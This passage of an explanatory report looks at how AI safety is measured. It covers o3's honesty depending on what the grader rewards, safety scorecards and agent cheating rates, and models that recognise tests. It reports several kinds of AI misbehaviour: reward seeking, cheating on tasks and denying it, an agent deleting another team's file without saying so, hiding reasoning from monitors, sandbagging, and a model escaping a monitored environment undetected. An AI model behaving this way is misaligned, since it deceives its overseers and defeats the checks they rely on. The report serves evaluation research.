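1. They wrote two sets of documents. One said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse.
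2. They trained one copy of the model on each set, because a model might disbelieve such claims, or suspect a test, if it read them in its instructions.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
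|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken the promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The large change came when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that the model could behave well, but whether it did depended on what it thought would be rewarded.

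A second experiment makes it less likely that later versions of o3 simply learn better from documents. Højmark and colleagues used documents to teach models that different authorities preferred different coding styles, such as double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more when it conflicted with that of users or developers. The results changed comparatively little over the training run when the conflict was between two other authorities. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

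In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't undermine the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

A basket of measures offers little protection against a model like the late o3. Five reward models can catch a trick that works on only one of them, but a reward-seeking model would adapt to whatever it believed the five rewarded in combination. Højmark and colleagues add that the usual remedy of training on a wider range of situations may fail, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets the maximum score in every situation.

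More varied training might even encourage a model to work out what the grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a developer divides the same training among a thousand environments instead of ten, a trick that works in only one gets a hundredth as much practice. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all thousand, so it gets as much practice as before.

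*Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy model. In the model, enough variety in the training environments makes reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in how common it is at the start multiplies the required variety by about the same factor. These predictions are about the variety of environments, not the number of measures in one reward, but in practice the two often grow together because a new kind of task usually needs its own grader.

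Honesty also works across many environments if graders reward it in all of them. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a much broader training programme. The examples came from health, law, engineering and other fields, and included incentives that competed with these traits. The model improved on dozens of evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception.

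That is encouraging evidence that varied training can spread good habits as well as bad ones. But a reward-seeking model could also do well on those evaluations if it believed the graders rewarded honesty. OpenAI could check by training two copies of the improved model on documents that make opposite claims about what the graders reward, then testing whether both stay honest.

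## Published safety scorecards for models and companies

Buyers, journalists and officials rarely test AI models themselves, so they rely on published results. Three scorecards take different approaches. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots by how often they give harmful answers. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It reports how models behave on 17 safety tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat.

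| | AI Safety Index | AILuminate | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | 37 indicators of company practice | Answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories | Misuse, safeguards and agents' behaviour |
| Who supplies the data | Companies, outside benchmarks and the press | MLCommons, which runs the test | Gray Swan, which runs the tests |
| How the parts combine | Average of six domain grades | Share of harmful answers, compared with a reference system | A separate result for each test |
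| Test items | Mostly public | Public practice prompts, hidden official ones | Private |
| How to gain without becoming safer | Sign pledges and publish policies | Refuse harmless requests too | Train on imitations of the scenarios |

### Nine companies and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

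| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
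| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helps offset its D+ for existential safety, although being open about a danger doesn't remove it. If each company's overall grade were instead its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. That would highlight each company's worst domain, but hide every difference among the six with an F.

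The average also depends on the number assigned to each letter grade. An F counts as 0 and a D- as 0.7, while the step from C to C+ adds only 0.3, so a failing company gains most from a first token effort. Yu and colleagues' criticism that few safety benchmarks justify their severity scales applies here too.

Small differences in grading can change a company's letter grade when its score is near a cutoff. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute's report lists its grade as a C in the main table and a C+ in the text. If four reviewers graded OpenAI in one domain, and two of them had raised their grades by a third of a letter, its overall score would have been 2.305.

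Several indicators are easy to satisfy. Five of the ten under information sharing record whether a company has signed, endorsed or answered something, and one of those five records whether it answered the institute's own survey. Four companies with no published safety framework got some credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Signing takes little effort, though it may lead to real work later.

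Other parts of the index are harder to game. The institute grades a company's whistleblowing policy separately from how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A company can't improve that record by rewriting its policy, but the record depends on somebody speaking out. Reviewers disagreed about what to conclude when no retaliation had been reported at the lower-graded companies.

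Companies can also become safer without raising their scores. The institute cannot assess how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

### Grades relative to a reference system

MLCommons released the first full version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, in December 2024. The benchmark sends a chatbot thousands of prompts on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and indiscriminate weapons, and other AI models judge the answers. The grade depends mostly on how the chatbot compares with a reference system.

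| Grade | Share of harmful answers | If the reference share is 2% | If the reference share is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference share | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.25% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference share | 1% to 3% | 0.25% to 0.75% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% | 0.75% to 1.5% |
| Poor | More than 3 times | Above 6% | Above 1.5% |

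A chatbot that gives harmful answers to 0.9 percent of the prompts is graded "Very Good" against one reference system but only "Fair" against another. The first Human Development Index had the same weakness. It scored countries relative to one another, so Kenya's score could fall because people in Japan lived longer. A relative grade helps a buyer choose between products, but it doesn't help much in judging whether 0.9 percent is tolerable, which surely depends on whether the harmful answers contain insults or instructions for a weapon.

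A chatbot that refused every request would do very well on the MLCommons benchmark, as on other refusal tests. It would earn an "Excellent" unless MLCommons also reported how it handled harmless requests. A developer could also submit a more cautious version of its chatbot than the one it sells, much as Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena.

### Twenty-five chances to cheat

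Gray Swan's cheating test covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

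OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margin of error puts the rate for Opus 5.5 between 1.2 and 7.8 percent. Chance can't explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates, but it could explain much of the gap between Opus 5.5 and the best Gemini model.

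Each result is an average over the 25 scenarios, which can hide a serious weakness. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, the same as a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first model would be a bad choice for one kind of job but a good one for the rest. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check for this pattern.

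The order changes on a test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Over 15 different attacks, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with a 2.3 and 2.5 percent chance of giving in, respectively, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan doesn't publish an average of the two tests, which would hide the models' different weaknesses. Even so, Faisal, InternetUA and the Chinese finance site 东方财富网 (*AI 作弊率测试出炉*, 2026) all put the cheating results in their headlines. Even if a publisher doesn't name an overall winner, the press may name one based on a single test.

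The number of attempts matters as well. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, which is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If 15 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

- GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 − 0.986¹⁵ = 19 percent
- Gemini 4 Neon: 1 − 0.943¹⁵ = 59 percent

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a good safeguard may stop a whole class of attacks. The calculation still shows why a low success rate per attempt can understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

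Cheating rates also depend on the kind of work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This was before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results don't contradict Gray Swan's, but they are a reason not to assume that a model with a low cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios would behave as well on other tasks.

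### What hidden questions protect

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which is a good defence against memorisation. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of prompts of a certain kind, and its developer obtains 300 of a test's 1,000 prompts and trains the model to refuse only those. Its measured failure rate falls to about 7 percent, but it would still fail on 10 percent of new prompts. An evaluator can detect this by testing the model on new prompts of equal difficulty and comparing the results. AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts allow a similar check, because a system that does much better on the practice prompts has probably trained on them.

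Test questions are harder to keep secret once they have been used, though, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question an evaluator sends. The company might promise not to keep or study them, but the evaluator would struggle to check. Replacing the questions regularly helps, but it makes this year's results harder to compare with last year's.

Hiding the questions also doesn't stop a developer from training its model on similar ones. Once Gray Swan has described a scenario about deleting another team's files, a company can write many more like it. This training makes the model safer if it learns to check who is using a file before deleting it. But the model may learn to be careful only in tasks that look like the test, which would raise its score without necessarily improving its behaviour at work. Testing it on kinds of scenarios that the publisher has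 never described would help show which it has learned.

When scenarios are secret, outsiders can't check whether they were fair or whether the evaluator was right to call something cheating. Efroni (2026), by contrast, released all the tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, along with records of what the agents did. People or AI models usually decide whether an agent has cheated, and both can be unreliable. Efroni therefore planted a known loophole in each task, so that a program can detect when an agent uses it.

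Anyone can check such results, but developers can train on the tasks, and the program detects only the loopholes that Efroni planted. A sensible compromise would be to publish scenarios in full after retiring them, so that outsiders could judge the quality of the test from questions that no longer count toward scores.

### Two models with the same average

AI developers' own frontier safety frameworks treat each danger separately instead of averaging them. In these documents, a company says which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate assessments for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with levels called "High" and "Critical". A model that is dangerously good at biology can't offset that by being poor at hacking.

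The same principle can apply to how often a model does something harmful. Here are two invented models, with the percentage of tests in which each one fails and the highest rate an evaluator will accept:

| Hazard | Limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with biological weapons | 1% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Helps with cyberattacks | 3% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Encourages self-harm | 2% | 1.7% | 1% |
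| Helps with fraud | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Cheats on tasks | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| **Average** | | **4.4%** | **4.4%** |

Only model A passes every threshold. Model B has the same average and is better on four of the five hazards, but it helps with biological weapons four times as often as the limit allows. Model B would still be unacceptable if its developer cut cheating from 7 to 2 percent, which would bring its average down to 3.4 percent.

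The geometric mean that UNDP adopted in 2010 would not help. After their scores are converted to success rates, the two models have geometric means of 95.5 and 95.6 percent, with model B slightly ahead. When every component is above 90 percent, the geometric mean is almost the same as the arithmetic mean.

Dividing each rate by its limit before averaging works better and gives 0.84 for model A and 1.33 for model B. But a model that helped with biological weapons twice as often as allowed and never failed at anything else would average only 0.4. No set of weights can fully replace a separate limit if strong results elsewhere still count in a model's favour.

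Separate thresholds have their own drawbacks. They don't distinguish a model that barely passes from one that passes easily, so they give a developer no reason to keep improving. Requiring a model to pass several tests also makes it more likely to fail by chance. If each of five independent tests has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing an acceptable model, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent. A developer who can repeat a test until the model passes benefits from chance instead. If an unacceptable model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, five independent tries raise that to 41 percent.

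Strict limits also require large tests. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than 1 percent of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A safety threshold protects people only if somebody has to act when a model crosses it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies rarely express their thresholds in numbers, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Meta does not disclose its thresholds, and xAI has no procedure that ties crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

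Companies can also move the threshold. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if necessary, but now promises only to consider it, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their commitments too. If every company makes its limits depend on what the others do, none is bound by its own limits, though a company might reasonably argue that pausing alone achieves little if a less careful rival carries on.

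In Colombia, where a cut-off on a poverty score decided something valuable, officials changed families' answers. A developer whose model is close to a dangerous level could instead test it less thoroughly, for example by giving it fewer attempts or weaker tools, and so find less capability than it has. The institute therefore grades how openly companies describe their efforts to bring out a model's full abilities. Outside testers would be a stronger safeguard, but reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

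An average may suit someone who wants a rough overall comparison of nine companies, but a threshold is better for deciding whether to release a model. That decision requires knowing the model's worst danger, which an average can hide.

### The case for a headline grade

A single grade attracts attention that 37 indicators would not. After the previous edition of the index, a Fortune headline named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their bad grades (Kulp, 2025, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*). Axios used the next edition to report, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that companies had weakened their commitments, which are set out in long policy documents that few people would otherwise read. The grades also let readers compare companies, even though each one writes its framework in its own terms.

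Publishers hope the attention will lead to competition over safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose of the 2024 edition was "not to shame anybody", according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch he hoped for a "race to the top", InternetUA reports. His company pays for its own public tests but also sells private ones to developers, a conflict of interest like the one Doing Business staff complained about.

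Companies object that outsiders see only part of their work. In July 2025 Google DeepMind told The Guardian that assessments by the institute and another group did not take all of its safety efforts into account. The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. A company can address this problem by letting independent auditors see its work and publish what they find.

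A company could object more strongly to the choice of indicators. One records whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be safe, a policy that a careful company could disagree with. Another covers serious incidents, which are likely to be more numerous at a company with hundreds of millions of users than at a small one with the same safeguards. Neither objection explains the failing grades of companies that have published no safety framework.

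### Did the grades change anything?

The institute graded eight of the nine companies in both December 2025 and July 2026. Only Meta improved, from D to D+. Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, as did OpenAI if its score of 2.28 counts as a C. Of the three companies in the Fortune headline, one improved and two did worse. The comparison is imperfect because the institute added two indicators, on incidents and military use, and one reviewer.

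Over a longer period, the leading companies' grades improved. In 2024 Anthropic had a C and the other five companies had a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed. By 2026 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached at least a C. Pressure from the grades could explain the improvement, but so could new laws. Five companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

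Meta's improvement shows how hard it is to isolate the effect. Meta answered the survey and published a more detailed framework, which may well have been a response to bad publicity, but it also weakened its commitment to pause. Its grade rose even so, because reviewers could see more of what Meta planned to do, and perhaps because Meta was doing more.

The clearest effect of published scorecards is on disclosure. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time". Five also took part in 2026, although xAI dropped out. Meta and Google DeepMind have disclosed details of their whistleblowing arrangements, partly through the survey. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work on a model only after staff had been using it widely inside the company for some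 time. The disclosure gives reviewers a specific practice to criticise, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI will test earlier next time.

The index has two new indicators, which cover how companies handle incidents and military work. If companies now improve in these areas faster than in similar practices that nobody grades, the index is probably part of the reason. A higher overall score would be much weaker evidence of its influence, since a company can raise its score by publishing what it was already doing.

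## Models that recognise a test

Every safety scorecard relies on models behaving in tests roughly as they do in ordinary use. This is less of a problem when measuring countries. Officials may falsify a literacy rate and families may mislead an interviewer, but a survey doesn't change whether people can read. An AI model may actually behave better during a test, so the tester can record its behaviour accurately and still misjudge how it behaves elsewhere.

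Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ability from a model's tendency to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested and act on the answer. The paper mentions an early case from 2024, in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that someone had inserted part of the material as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention".

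A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use because it thinks evaluators are watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing poorly.

### Asking the model

The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Li and colleagues report that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

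Suppose a model answers five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score is the share of answers in which the model calls it a test. Two tests score 0.8 and 0.6, and two real conversations score 0.6 and 0.4. Of the four ways to pair a test with a conversation, the test scores higher in three and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5 ÷ 4, or 0.875. If the questions themselves made the model more likely to answer "test" and added 0.2 to every score, the AUROC would stay the same. It could change if they raised some scores more than others.

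Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

The answers depend a lot on the question. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind tasks from two benchmarks of practical work, it hardly ever called them tests, but it nearly always did when they asked where the tasks came from. The choice of real conversations also matters. All the models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, so a study using mostly Claude conversations could get a different result from one using mostly Gemini conversations.

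Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably overstates how often it would recognise a test on its own, unless the model lies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the model's answer also doesn't show whether it recognised the test while it was answering the original prompt.

### Reading its reasoning and its internal states

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. Li and colleagues report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during its training.

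These counts are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that outsiders often see only part of the reasoning. The counts also vary widely between tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives a rate of 1 to 2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Li and colleagues cite tests in which the model reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs.

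Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness inside a model. They record its internal activity while it reads tests and ordinary prompts, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 for each of six open-weight models, measured at the layer where the probe worked best.

A probe can detect that a model recognises a test even if the model writes nothing about tests. But the probe may have learned only that test prompts are tidier than ordinary ones, and the model may draw no conclusion from that difference. Outsiders also can't use probes on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, because they can't see the models' internal activity.

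### What developers and AISI reported in 2026

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

Developers discuss the problem in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30 percent more written comments on being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, so a higher count needn't mean that a model recognises tests more often. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents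 involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to the trade site Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and tells readers to take the awareness findings into account. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats "Stealth and Situational Awareness" as a capability the company has to track, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks.

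The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of these models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

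The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 percent of runs in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, though it did not necessarily conclude that it was. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, however, stated outright that evaluators were reading its reasoning. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

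Models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did this with competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

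OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, while reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. If they are right, counts of how often models write that they are being tested will miss more cases each year, and a falling count could mean that models are recognising tests without writing it down.

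### One sign that gives away ten tests

Suppose a model would misbehave in real use, and any single safety test has a 30 percent chance of missing this. The table gives the chance that every test in a basket misses it, under three assumptions about why tests fail.

| Number of tests | The tests have unrelated flaws | The model recognises all the tests or none | A 5% chance that the model recognises all, otherwise unrelated flaws |
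|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 30% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 30% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 30% | 5.0% |

If a model has a 30 percent chance of recognising each test and the tests' flaws are unrelated, its chance of recognising all of them falls quickly as tests are added, to about 6 in a million for ten tests. If the same signs give away every test, ten tests are no better than one. If there is even a 5 percent chance that the model recognises the whole basket because of such shared signs, adding more similar tests cannot bring the overall chance below 5 percent.

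This greatly affects what an evaluator can conclude. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model would misbehave, and well-behaved models always pass. After ten passes, that chance falls to less than one in a million if the flaws are unrelated. It falls to about 1 in 180 with the 5 percent chance of recognising everything, and to 1 in 31 if the model recognises all or none, which is the same as after a single pass.

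As with reward models that share an error, no way of combining the scores helps, because the model does well on every test and passes every separate threshold. No single result stands out either, though one may when a developer trains a model specifically for one benchmark.

Real baskets probably fall between the extremes in the table. Li and colleagues found that three leading models, when asked, gave a subset of the benchmarks an average score above 0.83 on the scale where 1 means every answer calls a transcript a test. A basket can cover weapons, fraud and honesty and still consist entirely of invented scenarios, each with an obvious temptation. Building the tests in different ways protects against this kind of failure better than covering different subjects.

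### Does a model behave differently once it knows?

If recognising a test doesn't change what a model does, the table's assumptions are too pessimistic. Several studies support this view. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues that found only five of 25 models had a gap above 1 percent in how often they complied with requests. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that written awareness had a limited effect on behaviour.

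The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, improving them if the stated purpose was correct and worsening them if it was wrong.

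The tests made these six models look less safe than they were, which is reassuring about them but less so about later models. The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose of the test. Suppose a model handles 80 percent of real cases properly but only 70 percent of test cases, because it misreads what the test is for. If its successor guesses correctly and scores 95 percent on the test, the company can report a gain of 25 points even if the new model still handles 80 percent of real cases properly. The finding also fits the experiments in which o3's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

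Other studies have found that recognising a test does change how a model behaves. When Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress thoughts of being tested, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Hobbhahn reports more covert harmful behaviour when researchers removed models' awareness of being tested, and less when they added it. OpenAI accepts that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

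A small experiment suggests that newer models may be more sensitive to being told they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The line hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

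peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 across a set of such tasks. But on an ordinary coding task with an exploitable flaw it cheated too, and overall it seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If that holds up, the low rate on the tempting tasks is a poor guide to how honest the model is at work. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

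### Making tests harder to recognise

Evaluators can try to remove clues that a scenario is a test, for instance by replacing invented company names and implausibly convenient evidence, but it is hard to tell when they have succeeded. Suppose they rewrite 100 scenarios until a model stops mentioning tests. The model may take 60 of them as real and still recognise the other 40 as tests without saying so. Counting its written mentions would then give a recognition rate of zero, when the true rate is 40 percent. Hobbhahn worries that most fixes risk hiding awareness in this way without reducing it.

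*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues more generally that to check whether a test is realistic, evaluators need to know how the model behaves in real use, which is what the test was supposed to predict. Probes and counts of how often a model writes that it is being tested have the same problem, because evaluators have to validate them against real use too. Some situations also can't be reproduced in a test, since no responsible evaluator would give a model a real chance to cause a disaster.

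Evaluators can suppress a model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal activity, so the test doesn't have to look exactly like real use. Researchers tried this on a model they had trained to add type hints, a kind of optional label in computer code, only during evaluations. When they pushed its internal activity towards that of real use, it added fewer type hints. They could check the result because they knew in advance how the model should behave in real use. Nobody knows beforehand how a commercial model would behave if it were fully convinced it was in real use, and usually only its developer can change its internal activity.

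### Tests drawn from real use

OpenAI has tried to test models without inventing scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. The prompts contain few signs of a test because they were real requests. In trials with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

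Outsiders without access to OpenAI's records can use public ones. OpenAI compared predictions made from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with the actual rates of bad behaviour in its own products. For 95 percent of the predictions, the true rate was within a factor of about 11. That is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, since the rates differed by a factor of up to 10,000, but far too imprecise for a safety threshold. If the limit were 1 percent and the prediction 0.5 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 5.5 percent.

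Replaying conversations also works badly for rare dangers. If one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to build a weapon, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. A replay also can't show where the new model would have led a conversation, because the earlier part is fixed. Invented scenarios are still necessary for such cases, even if models recognise many of them. A basket that includes both kinds of test is better than a larger basket of only one kind, because the signs that let a model recognise an invented scenario are mostly absent from a replay.

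Companies can also watch what models do after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that look for hidden problems. Monitoring covers the behaviour people care about, but it may find harm only after it has happened. A model may also act differently if it knows about the monitor. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

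AISI's results suggest that monitors which see only a model's actions are also becoming less effective. In AISI's least protected simulated environment, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.
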